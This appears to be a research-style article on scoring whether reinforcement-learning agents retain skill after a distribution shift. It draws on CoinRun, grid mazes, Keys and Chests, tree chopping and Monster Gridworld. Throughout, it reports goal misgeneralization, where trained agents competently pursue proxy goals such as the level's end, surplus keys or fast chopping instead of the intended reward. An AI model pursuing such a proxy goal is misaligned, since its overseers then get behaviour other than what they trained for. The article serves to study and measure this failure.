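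Running the original agent on levels like those in training shows how often it fails when nothing has changed. Langosco and colleagues measured capability failure this way in CoinRun, counting how often the agent died or got stuck on levels drawn from its training environment. A low failure rate means that the agent did learn to play, and it rules out mundane faults such as a damaged copy of the network.

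The CoinRun experiment measured the rate of capability failure on unshifted levels and the rate of goal misgeneralization on shifted ones, so the first rate cannot show whether the shift caused a loss of skill. The agent might play perfectly with the coin at the end of the level and erratically when the coin is halfway along. A closer comparison would run the agent on the same layouts twice, once with the coin at the end and once with it moved, and check whether the agent handles the same obstacles equally well in both.

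Researchers who study animal memory face a similar problem in the Morris water maze, which Richard Morris developed around 1980. A rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. Over repeated trials, a healthy rat learns where the platform is from landmarks around the room. A rat that takes a long time may have failed to learn or remember the place, but it may also see poorly, swim badly or make little effort to get out. Experimenters therefore also run trials with a visible platform, often marked with a flag. If the rat swims straight to the visible platform but searches at length for the hidden one, poor swimming or lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. These trials are less conclusive about eyesight, because a rat may be able to see a flag in the pool but not the landmarks around the room.

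## Scoring navigation by where episodes end

The simplest way to compare an agent's skill across runs is to sort its episodes by outcome. In CoinRun, the agent can touch the coin, reach the far wall without touching it, die on the way, or get stuck. If an agent often misses the coin but still reaches the wall as often as a good player would, it has probably kept its skill. If it mostly dies or gets stuck, it has probably lost some of it.

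### Sorting the episodes

The game's own record of an episode isn't enough to score navigation, because reaching the wall doesn't end a CoinRun episode. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) shows a trained agent that keeps jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin sits in view behind the agent. That episode can only end at the time limit, just like an episode in which the agent sits under a ledge near the start. An experimenter therefore has to log the character's position and count an arrival when the character first reaches the wall, even if it dies there later.

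| Outcome | How the episode ends | What the count can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the coin | At the touch | The agent may have hit the coin by accident |
| Reaches the wall without the coin | Usually at the time limit | The level may be easy enough for an agent with no skill |
| Dies on the way | At the collision | The agent may have passed many obstacles first |
| Gets stuck | At the time limit | The agent may be trying to get something out of reach |

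The last row comes up in practice. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect keys and open chests in a maze. The top right corner of the screen displays the keys the agent already holds, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them. It could find its way around the maze, but a simple count would list it as stuck.

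An agent can also get stuck because its goal is harder to reach than the intended one. In another level from Armstrong and colleagues, the trained agent stayed on the left, away from the monsters ahead. An agent they had retrained to collect coins jumped straight to the coin, which ended the episode before the monsters could reach the agent. The first agent's failure shows that it could not get past the monsters, but the intended goal of collecting the coin did not require that.

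### The main CoinRun experiment

Koch and colleagues first described the CoinRun experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in revised form in 2022. Koch's team trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. They wanted varied levels because an agent trained on too few tends to memorise sequences of actions. Such an agent fails after almost any shift, whatever its goal.

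The test levels differed from the training levels in their layouts, which were new, and in the position of the coin, which was in a random, accessible place. New layouts alone should have hurt performance only slightly. In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to play new levels about as well as familiar ones, and these agents had trained on 100,000. On the test levels, they often missed the coin and continued to the end of the level.

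Koch and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 per cent of the time, and tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They reported the rates of two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end. In an objective failure, their term for goal misgeneralization, the agent missed the coin but reached the end.

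Objective failures became rarer as the share of random coins rose. Commenting on the forum post by jbkjr and Langosco, adamShimi read the graph as showing that 2 per cent was enough to cut these failures to about a third. If the percentage refers to levels, that is about 2,000 of the 100,000.

### Why capability failures rose

In the same graph, capability failures became more frequent as the coin moved more often in training, and adamShimi asked why. He suggested that a few randomly placed coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it has learned a better strategy, and he wondered how to test this. As of September 2025, neither jbkjr nor Langosco had replied under the post.

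The answer depends partly on which levels the failures come from. The 2021 texts present both rates as results from the test environment, but in the 2022 version the capability failures come from levels like those in training. If each agent played its own mixture of training levels, the agents trained with more random coins also faced more of them when their failures were counted, and some of those coins would have been on awkward ledges. If the agents played the other levels equally well, this could explain a rise in the capability failure rate of at most 10 percentage points for the agent trained with 10 per cent random coins, and at most 2 points for the one trained with 2 per cent.

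The rise could also occur because an agent looking for coins takes more detours and so meets more hazards. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could run every agent on one fixed set of levels with the coin at the end. If the rise disappears, the mixture of levels caused it. If it remains, training the agents further would test adamShimi's suggestion, since a half-learned skill should improve with practice.

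The rise also affects how to interpret the drop in objective failures. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent trained without random coins ends 60 of 100 test episodes at the wall, 35 at the coin, and 5 dead or stuck. An agent trained with 2 per cent random coins ends only 20 at the wall. If its capability failures stay at 5, it ends 75 episodes at the coin. If they rise to 20, it ends only 60 there, and more than a third of the drop in objective failures is due to worse play. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs counts of all four outcomes (wall, coin, death and stuck) from the same test levels.

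### Evidence of survival after the shift

No CoinRun replication from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often agents die or reach the end of the level once the coin has moved. The 2022 replication by Shah and colleagues reports average reward, which doesn't show how often either happens. Evidence that agents survive on these shifted levels therefore has to come from other experiments.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) provide some indirect evidence in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun and ran it on 1,000 levels with moved coins, where it could ask an expert agent for its next action. In one set of methods, the agent asked whenever its choice of action was unusually uncertain compared with training. It asked most often at the far right wall and rarely when it came across the coin.

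The agent asked for help at the wall, so it must have reached the wall in at least some episodes. But the number of requests could exaggerate how many. An agent that reaches the wall after 200 steps can spend another 800 there, asking repeatedly, so a minority of episodes could produce most of the requests. The expert also chose the action each time the agent asked for help, so the agent did not always reach the wall entirely by itself.

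Abdel Sadek and colleagues directly measured where agents arrived in mazes after the shift. They calculated each agent's proxy return, the return it would have earned if the proxy goal had been rewarded instead of the true goal. On distinguishing levels, trends in proxy return mirrored those in true return, and they concluded that the agents had kept enough skill to pursue the proxy.

The keys game, where the proxy is not a place, was scored by how many keys the mouse was carrying. With at most three chests to open, a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many. These results support a claim of retained skill in mazes better than anything published for CoinRun. But nothing in the corner maze can kill the mouse, so the result there is about finding a route, not dodging enemies.

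### What videos can show

Much of the case that CoinRun agents keep their skill rests on videos, which persuaded well-informed viewers. Jacob Hilton, for example, commented on the post by jbkjr and Langosco that the agent was without doubt best described as trying to reach the end of the level. A good clip shows details that a count leaves out, such as whether the agent waits for an enemy to turn round or just happens to jump at the right moment.

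The main weakness of clips as evidence is selection. Researchers have a reason to publish a clip of an agent that jumps over a coin and runs to the wall, because it is a clearer demonstration than a clip of one that dies at the second saw. Another commenter, Neel Nanda, asked for short, shareable clips of "some of the best bits". The cherry-picked CoinRun clips that Shah and colleagues published show that an agent can cross some shifted levels skilfully, but not how often it does.

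Random selection removes this bias, but a small sample still gives an imprecise estimate. If an agent survives in all of 20 randomly chosen clips, its true death rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, using a 95 per cent confidence limit. A script can log 1,000 episodes with little effort and give a far more precise estimate. Videos are more useful afterwards, for checking that the script sorts episodes correctly and for finding out why the agent died.

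### How far an agent can get without skill

A high arrival rate is good evidence of navigation skill only if an unskilled agent would arrive less often. CoinRun levels contain stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms that kill the character if it falls in. The level generator varies the number of platform sections and the placement of crates and obstacles. Crossing a hard level takes well-timed jumps, but many levels are not hard.

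A scripted policy that only runs right and jumps can show how well an agent can do without looking at the level. Armstrong and colleagues tested a script that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It touched the moved coin in 55.50 per cent of levels. An agent trained as in the original experiment touched it in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it is small for 200 million steps of training.

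The paper promotes a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, where Armstrong worked, so an independent check would be welcome. Armstrong and colleagues also note that their score differs considerably from the one in the original experiment. They report that one of its authors confirmed that the original used a different baseline and considered the paper's scoring method reasonable.

They suggest that the agent has a small lead because it learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. That is plausible, but a skilled agent should get past far more coins than the script, so one might expect it to bump into many more. It may jump more cleanly and pass over more of them, or it may have lost some of its skill on the shifted levels. Coin counts can't distinguish between these explanations, but counts of deaths and arrivals could.

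The script's arrival rate can be roughly estimated from its coin rate. Suppose that coins are spread evenly along the level and that the script runs a constant risk $\lambda$, per level length, of dying or getting stuck. If it touches a share $h$ of the coins it gets as far as, then

$$0.555 = h\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda}}{\lambda},$$

and it reaches the end in a share $e^{-\lambda}$ of levels. If it touches every coin it gets to, it reaches the end about 27 per cent of the time. If it touches three-quarters of them, the figure is about 53 per cent.

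A separate measurement falls in the same range. Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with masked observations to find out what score is trivially achievable in each Procgen game. In CoinRun, they put this score at 5 out of 10. The coin was at the end, so a policy that could see nothing crossed about half of the levels. Reaching the end of half the shifted levels is therefore not yet evidence of skill.

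Cobbe and colleagues use the blind policy's score as the zero point when they compare results across games, and the same adjustment works for arrivals. If $a$ is the agent's arrival rate and $f$ the unskilled policy's, the agent's skill score is

$$s = \frac{a-f}{1-f}.$$

With $f = 0.5$, an agent that arrives 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8, and one that arrives 60 per cent of the time scores 0.2. Both rates should be measured on the same levels, in a version of the game where touching the coin does not end the episode.

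Averages also hide how much levels differ. Cobbe and colleagues describe one CoinRun level where a random agent is extremely unlikely ever to reach the coin. An agent trained on that level alone still averaged 0 after 200 million steps. An experimenter can therefore run the script several times on every test level and keep only the levels it rarely finishes. An agent that reaches the end of those levels must be reacting to what it sees.

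### Deaths per obstacle and time stuck

Even on well-chosen levels, an outcome records only how the episode ended, though the agent may have passed dozens of hazards before then. In CoinRun, the most useful indicator that draws on more of the episode is probably the number of deaths per obstacle met, where an obstacle counts as met once the character comes within a fixed distance of it.

The death rate per obstacle corrects for how far the agent travels. Suppose an agent meets 20 obstacles per level, with the coin at the end, and dies in 10 per cent of levels. Its risk of dying is about 0.5 per cent at each obstacle. On shifted levels, the agent often touches the coin by accident, which ends the episode early, so it meets only 10 obstacles on average. If it still dies in 10 per cent of levels, it looks as skilled as before, but its risk at each obstacle has doubled.

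Counting deaths separately for saws, enemies and chasms can also reveal a partial loss of skill. For example, an agent might still clear every chasm but now run into enemies, perhaps because a coin in the middle of the level disturbs how it perceives moving objects. Death rates are comparable only between runs of the same version of the game. The original CoinRun painted the character's velocity onto the image, but the Procgen version does not, and Cobbe and colleagues say this makes the Procgen version significantly more difficult.

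In CoinRun, counting collisions adds no information beyond counting deaths, because the first collision is fatal. Collisions are more informative in games where the agent survives them. In the game with apples, shields and monsters, Shah and colleagues subtract 1 point each time an agent without a shield meets a monster, and the episode continues, so one episode can provide several observations. Meeting a monster while holding a shield should not count as a mistake, since it destroys the monster.

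Time stuck is harder to define fairly. One measure counts the steps an agent spends within any small area and records separately whether that area is next to the end wall. This is more neutral than counting the steps since the character last got further to the right, which treats progress towards the proxy goal as the only kind of progress. For example, the coin-seeking agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained turned back from the right-hand wall to fetch a coin it had passed, and the second measure would count that whole trip as time stuck.

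## Scoring efficiency against the best possible behaviour

Reaching a far wall or a corner is weaker evidence of skill than reaching it by a short route, because an agent that wanders can also get there before time runs out. In the T-shaped maze described earlier, the corner is five steps from the start. A mouse that moves in a random open direction at every step needs 43 steps on average to get there. Within 128 steps, the episode limit in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this mouse reaches the corner about 96 per cent of the time, but it takes the direct route only about 4 per cent of the time.

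### Success weighted by path length

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a score for robots and simulated agents that find their way around buildings. They called it success weighted by path length, or SPL. Over $N$ episodes,

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{L_i}{\max(P_i, L_i)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $L_i$ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the target, and $P_i$ is the length of the path the agent took. The maximum keeps the score from going above 1 when an agent stops just short of the target but close enough to count as a success.

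An experimenter can test whether an agent has kept its skill by using the proxy location as the target. If the shortest path to the corner is 20 steps and the agent takes 25, the episode scores 20/25, or 0.8. The random mouse in the T-shaped maze averages only about 0.25, even though it nearly always arrives.

Agents that behave very differently can have the same SPL. Anderson and colleagues point out that an agent scores 0.5 if it takes the shortest route in half the episodes and fails in the rest, and also if it always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. In a maze with moved cheese, the first agent may be going for the cheese when it fails, while the second may be searching or hesitating. An experimenter should therefore report the arrival rate and the average of $L/P$ over successful episodes as well as SPL.

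Anderson and colleagues expected 0.5 to be a good score in a complex building the agent has never seen. That standard is too low for these mazes, because the mouse observes the whole maze and doesn't need to explore it. A better standard is the same agent's score in mazes like those it trained on.

They also wanted agents to have an action to declare that they have finished, since an agent that ends an episode just by touching the target may "merely stumble upon the goal". CoinRun and maze agents have no such action, but the experimenter can instead record when the mouse first reaches the corner and whether it then stays nearby. Navigation researchers make a similar comparison. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still uses SPL as a key metric, alongside a more lenient success rate that counts any episode in which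 the agent comes close to the target, even if it moves on. A large gap between the lenient and the ordinary rate means the agent has trouble learning when to stop. For a mouse tested on a proxy location, it could also mean that the corner was never its destination.

### Problems with path length

Two years later, *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) listed several faults of SPL that it said specialists understood but others might not. One is that all failures score zero. An agent that travels 30 metres and stops just outside the target area gets the same score as one that never moves. This is a serious problem when the experimenter is guessing at the agent's goal. If a mouse competently heads for a square three steps from the corner, its SPL for the corner is 0, which looks like a total loss of skill. Its distance from the corner at the end of each episode would reveal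 the mistake.

Pass-or-fail scoring also makes the average noisy. Suppose an agent always walks nearly the same route, which scores 0.8 if the agent stops inside the target area and 0 if it doesn't. If it stops inside half the time, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, and the average of 100 episodes has a standard error of 0.04.

SPL also ignores time the agent spends without travelling. A robot can turn on the spot for free, and a mouse can push against a wall for 40 steps and still score 1 if it then walks straight to the corner. Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, proposed replacing distance with time:

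$$\text{SCT} = S\,\frac{T}{\max(C, T)},$$

where $C$ is the time the agent took and $T$ is the shortest possible time, given how the agent can move. Their main concern was that the shortest path is often not the fastest. A robot that can drive in curves may save time by swinging wide around an obstacle, but SPL favours the tight turn.

In a grid maze, every move takes one step, so $T$ is the number of steps in the shortest path. The mouse that wasted 40 steps on a 20-step route scores 20/60, or about 0.33. $T$ is harder to find in CoinRun, because the fastest crossing depends on jumps and moving enemies. The best time that any good player achieves on a level could replace it.

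Batra and colleagues warn against comparing SPL between sets of routes with very different lengths. An agent that wastes five steps scores 0.5 on a 5-step route, 0.8 on a 20-step route and 0.9 on a 45-step route. Moving the cheese usually changes the length of the route, so an agent's score for reaching it could change even if its skill did not. The distance to the corner stays the same, so the corner is a more reliable target for a before-and-after comparison. This comparison works best on matched levels, excluding any where the cheese is on the way to the corner.

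### Scoring a rate of collection

Path length measures efficiency only when the goal has a destination. The tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues has no destination, but their affinity measure can score how fast it chops trees. The measure places a policy on a scale from a random policy (0) to a greedy one (1). If a random policy chops 4 trees in a test, a greedy policy that always goes for trees chops 40, and the agent chops 22, the agent's affinity is (22 − 4)/(40 − 4), or 0.5.

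The agent lives on a 10-by-10 grid that holds at most 10 trees. When $n$ trees are standing, the probability that a new one appears is

$$r = \max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 11}\right).$$

If this is the probability at each step, it is about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.17 with three and 0.09 with one. With no trees left, the average wait is a million steps. The best long-term policy is to chop slowly when trees are scarce, but the proxy is to chop as fast as possible.

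At first, the agent acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually 10 trees. Its reward rose as it learned to chop, until it had wiped out the trees in most of the 256 copies of its training environment. It then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to spare the last few trees. Eventually, it chopped little more than a random policy would when fewer than seven trees were standing, and the environments usually had between six and nine. In separate runs where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still chopped them all down and never recovered.

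Reward alone could not distinguish these stages, because it was low both at the start, when the agent could not chop, and after the agent had chopped everything down. Affinity was near zero at the start and clearly positive just before the collapse, which is evidence that the agent caused the collapse by chopping skilfully.

The result depends on how the test places the trees. Shah and colleagues scattered them at random and ran each policy 100 times for every number of trees. In the ongoing environment, an agent tends to chop nearby trees first, so the last three trees may be harder to reach than three randomly placed trees in the test. Affinity also doesn't show why the agent chopped too fast. Better chopping had always brought more reward until then, so the agent may have acquired the wrong goal, or it may not yet have learned that an empty forest hardly grows back.

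### Regret under two goals

Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible return. In the notation used earlier for returns, the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under goal $R$ is

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

The experimenter can calculate the efficiency score twice from the same recordings, once for the intended goal and once for the proxy. The table shows both scores for the T-shaped maze with the cheese at the dead end, opposite the corner. The cheese and the corner are each five steps away, the discount factor is 0.999, and the episode ends when the mouse takes the cheese or after 128 steps.

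| What the mouse does | Regret for the cheese | Regret for the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the cheese | 0 | 0.996 |
| Goes straight to the corner and stays | 0.996 | 0 |
| Visits the corner, then takes the cheese | 0.006 | 0 |
| Stays stuck at the start | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Moves at random | about 0.07 | about 0.5 |

The stuck mouse and the corner-seeking mouse have the same regret for the cheese, so only the last column distinguishes them. Both returns need a baseline because the random mouse often reaches each goal by chance. In such a small maze, it nearly always finds the cheese in time, even if it visits the corner first, and it reaches the corner before the cheese half the time.

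*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines goal misgeneralization in almost these terms. The agent's behaviour must be optimal for the training objective in every training situation. In the new situations, it must be optimal for some other objective and "very suboptimal" for the original one. In the table, only the mouse that stays in the corner fits the second part of this definition. But real agents are rarely optimal, and the definition sets no numerical threshold for "very suboptimal". An experimenter therefore has to choose how much regret to allow under each goal before looking at the results.

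### Proxy return in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used proxy return in their three grid worlds (the corner maze, the dish maze, and the game of keys and chests). They tested each agent for 512 steps on 256 distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can keep the agent from achieving the intended goal, and on 256 non-distinguishing levels. A high return on non-distinguishing levels shows that the agent learned to play, and a high proxy return on distinguishing levels shows that it can still reach the proxy goal after the shift. When an agent had both results but a low intended return on distinguishing levels, they treated it as a case of goal misgeneralization.

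In the corner and dish mazes, all the agents had high returns on non-distinguishing levels, whatever the training method or mixture of levels. The same was true in the keys game, except that agents trained only on levels with ten keys and three chests did worse with three keys and ten chests, which they had never seen. On distinguishing levels, ordinary agents had low intended returns and high proxy returns when such levels were rare in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present the proxy returns only as curves, which show the overall pattern. An exact estimate of how close the agents came to pursuing the proxy perfectly would need the underlying numbers.

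The dish maze gives the clearest separation because the episode ends when the mouse takes either the cheese or the dish, so it can't collect both on levels where the two are apart. If an agent took the cheese in 15 per cent of episodes and the dish in 75 per cent (invented figures), it reached neither in the remaining 10 per cent. That 10 per cent is an upper limit on how often the agent failed at both tasks, and finding it doesn't require sorting through videos.

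Anyone repeating this kind of test should average the episodes within each level before averaging across levels. In 512 steps, a mouse that finds the cheese in 10 steps plays about 51 episodes, while a mouse that never finds it plays four. If a mouse always succeeds in one level and always fails in another, its success rate over all 55 episodes is 93 per cent, though it can solve only half the levels.

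### The highest score an agent could get

Some of the mazes have no solution, so even a perfect agent scores below 100 per cent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore used the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the maximum to expect. If the best of these agents averages 0.90 and the agent under test averages 0.45, the agent under test gets half of the return realistically available. A shortest-path calculation gives the exact maximum, which a trained agent only approximates because it has its own weaknesses.

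The proxy goal needs its own ceiling, which can be much lower than the intended goal's. In the distinguishing levels of the corner maze, the generator makes each square a wall with a probability of 25 per cent, apparently including the corner. Even when the corner is open, walls cut it off from the mouse about 18 per cent of the time. A perfect corner-seeking mouse would therefore reach the corner in about 0.75 × 0.82, or 62 per cent, of these levels, and in slightly fewer if cheese blocks the only route. A proxy return of 0.55 is close to the best possible here, though it would look mediocre against a maximum of 1. The simplest solution is to use only levels where the mouse can reach both the cheese and the corner.

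For the two cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the best return from the shortest path. In the keys game, the order of collection matters, so their program checked 21,600 possible sequences of keys and chests in each level and kept the best.

When no such calculation is possible, the highest return an agent has achieved in a level can replace the true maximum. This estimate is risky for diagnosis because a mouse that has never taken the cheese has a best and current return of 0, so its estimated regret is 0, the same as a perfect mouse's. In the keys game, where agents rarely open all three chests by chance, one training method that relied on this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

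That method belongs to a family that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested as a remedy for goal misgeneralization. These methods keep choosing training levels where the agent's regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains more on those levels. In the corner maze, all of these methods prevented the failure when 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. The most flexible method, using exact regret, worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried.

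The successful agents had the same network design and number of training steps as the agents that failed, so the test levels were not too hard for such a network.

### When efficiency misleads

The usefulness of an efficiency score depends on the goal it assumes. Low regret for the corner is good evidence of skill if a random policy would have much higher regret. But high regret for both the corner and the cheese does not prove a loss of skill, because the agent may be competently pursuing a goal the experimenter has not thought of. Low regret can also be consistent with several goals. In the T-shaped maze, a mouse that always turns left has no regret for the corner, whether or not reaching the corner is its goal.

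When the discount is weak, small detours barely change regret. With a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that takes 25 steps to reach a corner 20 steps away earns 0.976 instead of 0.981. Its regret is only 0.005, while its SPL is 0.8. Even a mouse that arrives on the last of 128 steps earns 0.88. Discounted proxy return therefore mostly measures whether the agent arrives, and path length is needed to judge the route. The weak discount also gave the agent little incentive during training to avoid small detours, so a skilled agent may never have been perfectly efficient.

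Random actions lower efficiency without any change in skill. Many trained policies assign a probability to each action and draw one at every step. Suppose a mouse in a long corridor takes the correct step 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. The random forward and backward steps cancel out, so it advances 0.9 squares per step on average and needs about 22 steps to cover 20 squares. Its score is about 0.9 even though its most probable action is always correct. The experimenter should use the same rule for choosing actions before and after the shift, and could also run the agent with its most probable action each time to measure how much of the inefficiency comes from random actions.

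A memorised route poses the opposite problem, because it can be perfectly efficient. If the maze and the start never change, an agent can score 1 by repeating a fixed list of 20 moves without looking at the walls. Anderson and colleagues ask experimenters to report exactly how much prior experience an agent had of a test environment. New mazes rule out a memorised list of moves. Within a single maze, the experimenter can start the agent from many squares. An agent following a fixed list will then usually run into a wall, and one that must stumble across a familiar route before following it will take long detours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied both the walls and the mouse's starting square in their main tests, so a fixed list of moves could not have produced the high proxy returns.

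## Scoring plan coherence

Plan coherence is the degree to which an agent's successive actions fit together as steps towards one outcome. Efficiency scores can't show whether those steps depend on one another, because an agent that repeats a memorised list of moves can be perfectly efficient. To measure coherence, an experimenter needs tasks in which one step is useful only because of another. A coherent agent reaches its subgoals in an order that works, accepts a short-term loss for a later gain, and resumes progress towards the outcome after a disturbance.

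### Subgoals in a workable order

Langosco and colleagues built their game Keys and Chests from Heist, a Procgen maze game, following Barnett's 2019 suggestion. The agent picks up a key by touching it. If it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, one key is used up and the agent earns a reward. Collecting keys earns no reward in itself. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless.

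In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues described its goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggested that the agent may have learned this goal because collecting keys offers more frequent successes than opening chests.

An obvious way to score order is to measure how often the agent has a key in hand when it reaches a chest. This score needs a baseline, which depends on the ratio of keys to chests. If an agent visits three keys and six chests in random order, the chance that it has a key at every chest until it has used all three keys is 5 in 84, or about 6 per cent. With six keys and three chests, the chance that it has a key at every chest is 48 in 84, or about 57 per cent. A workable order is therefore strong evidence of planning in the training mazes, where chests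 outnumber keys, but weak evidence in the test mazes, where keys outnumber chests.

For stronger evidence, the experimenter can use a maze with a chest near the start and a key further away, and run the agent in it twice, once starting with a key and once without. An agent that plans for the chest goes straight to it when it holds a key and fetches the key first when it doesn't. An agent that visits whatever is nearest reaches the chest first both times, and one that collects keys for their own sake reaches the key first both times.

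The agent's average return was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. Collecting surplus keys can't explain much of the drop, since detours barely reduce the return if the agent still opens the last chest in time. Unless the test mazes had fewer chests that the agent could open, most of the loss must come from chests it never opened.

### Chasing the keys in the display

Some chests stayed unopened because the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys drawn in its inventory display.

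The agent may be moving towards the display because its goal is to collect keys. Once it has emptied the maze, the keys drawn in the display are the only ones left in view. Keys were scarce in training and the agent could usually use each one soon, so it probably seldom saw a row of unused keys, and training had little opportunity to discourage it from pursuing them. Moving towards the display also takes some navigation.

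The chase could equally be a breakdown, because it gains no keys and so the agent fails at the proxy goal as well as the intended one. The agent would score well at staying close to pictures of keys, but nobody would have named that task before watching the test. On this reading, the agent does not perceive the difference between a key it can take and a picture of a key it already holds.

The agent's persistence doesn't favour either reading. Its network had no memory and processed one image at a time, so if the agent pushed against a wall and the image stayed the same, the network produced the same action probabilities again, however long the agent had been pushing. An agent like this can get caught in such a loop whether or not it is pursuing anything.

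An experimenter could test these interpretations by moving the display to another corner. If the agent follows the display, the pictures attract it. If the agent still goes to the top right, it has a habit tied to that location. Hiding the display would be a worse test, because a memoryless agent can only see whether it holds a key by looking there. Until someone runs such a test, it is safest to count these episodes separately. They show a skill that training seldom required, and they are not evidence that the agent has forgotten how to cross a maze.

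### Accepting a cost for a later gain

Fetching a shield in Monster Gridworld is a simple example of accepting a loss for a later benefit. Shah and colleagues start each episode on a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when it meets a monster, unless it uses up a shield to destroy the monster. Monsters chase the agent and are slightly faster than it is, because they have a 20 per cent chance of moving twice in a turn. Picking up a shield earns no points and takes steps the agent could have spent on apples, so it helps only if a monster later reaches the agent.

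Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so their training was compatible with a range of goals, from the intended preference for shields only while there are monsters to a preference for shields at all times. A comparison with agents trained on longer episodes showed that these agents collected too many shields in the 200-step tests, but they collected fewer than an agent that always prefers shields would. Shah and colleagues placed them in the middle of the range.

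A result in the middle could have several explanations. Each agent might trade shields against apples at a steady rate, for example by taking a shield whenever it is no more than three steps further away than the nearest apple. That would be a coherent goal, though less simple than the extreme proxy. Some of the eight agents might pursue shields all the time and others hardly at all. Or the agents might choose between the two objects roughly at random once the monsters are gone, which would be a partial loss of coherence. The published curves are averages over agents and episodes, so they are consistent with all three explanations.

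To separate them, the experimenter can log every choice between a shield and an apple, the distance to each, and whether any monsters remain. An agent with the intended goal takes long detours for shields while monsters remain, but no detours once they are gone. An agent that always prefers shields takes the same detours whether or not monsters remain. If an agent's choices hardly depend on distance or on monsters, it is not weighing costs against gains. The inventory holds at most ten shields, so the log should also show whether the agent keeps heading for shields when it can't carry any more.

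Some behavior that loses points looks like incompetence at first. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained on a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent loses 0.1 points for every step, and earns 1 for placing a box and 10 for finishing the puzzle. It still sometimes walked in a circle back to the same square without touching a box.

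Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that the agent moves in circles to gain computing time before it commits to a push. Most of the circles began in the first five steps of a level. When they made the network wait for six steps at the start, about 75 per cent of these early circles disappeared. They also replaced individual circles with pauses of the same length, and in at least 60 per cent of levels the agent then followed its original path for 30 steps or more. They acknowledge that a small share of the circles may be accidental. An efficiency score would have counted all the circles as wasted steps. An experimenter who sees an agent dither after a shift should therefore check whether it also did so in training and whether a forced pause stops it.

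### Recovery after a disturbance

If an agent's steps serve one outcome, changing its circumstances mid-episode should change the steps but not the outcome. The simplest such change is to move the agent to another square. The experimenter then records whether it still reaches the same destination and how efficiently it gets there from the new square. The experimenter should compare these results with undisturbed runs in the same maze, because some squares are harder to leave than others.

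Langosco and colleagues' simulated agent with one memorised route shows what a loss of skill would look like in this test. They also scripted an agent with a changed goal on the same 20-by-20 grid. From a random starting square, this agent takes the shortest path to where the target used to be. Trained agents may be less clear-cut than these two.

Blocking the route is a harder test, because the agent has to give up a path that used to work. The experimenter needs a maze with loops, unlike Procgen's, so that a detour exists. Suppose the direct route to the corner takes 20 steps and the best detour takes 26. When a wall closes the direct route, an agent that adapts arrives after about 26 steps, while one that relies on habit pushes against the wall or turns back and forth in front of it. A control run should add a wall somewhere off the route. If the agent also does worse in that run, the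 cause was the unfamiliar change to the maze rather than the blocked path.

For a memoryless agent, being moved to a new square is the same as starting there, so a good recovery shows that its policy works from many squares, not that it held a plan and revised it. An agent with memory may carry over an intention from before the move, and a few steps of confusion followed by a direct route would be a sign that it revised its plan.

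### Consistency across repeated runs

Coherence can also show up across episodes. An agent pursuing a wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas one that has lost its skill may end up anywhere. Statisticians use bias and variance to separate these patterns. Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right one, and variance measures how widely outcomes scatter around that average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance.

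Suppose a target is at position 0 in a long corridor, and three agents each make four runs.

| Final positions | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| −6, 6, −6, 6 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 12 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 0.75 |

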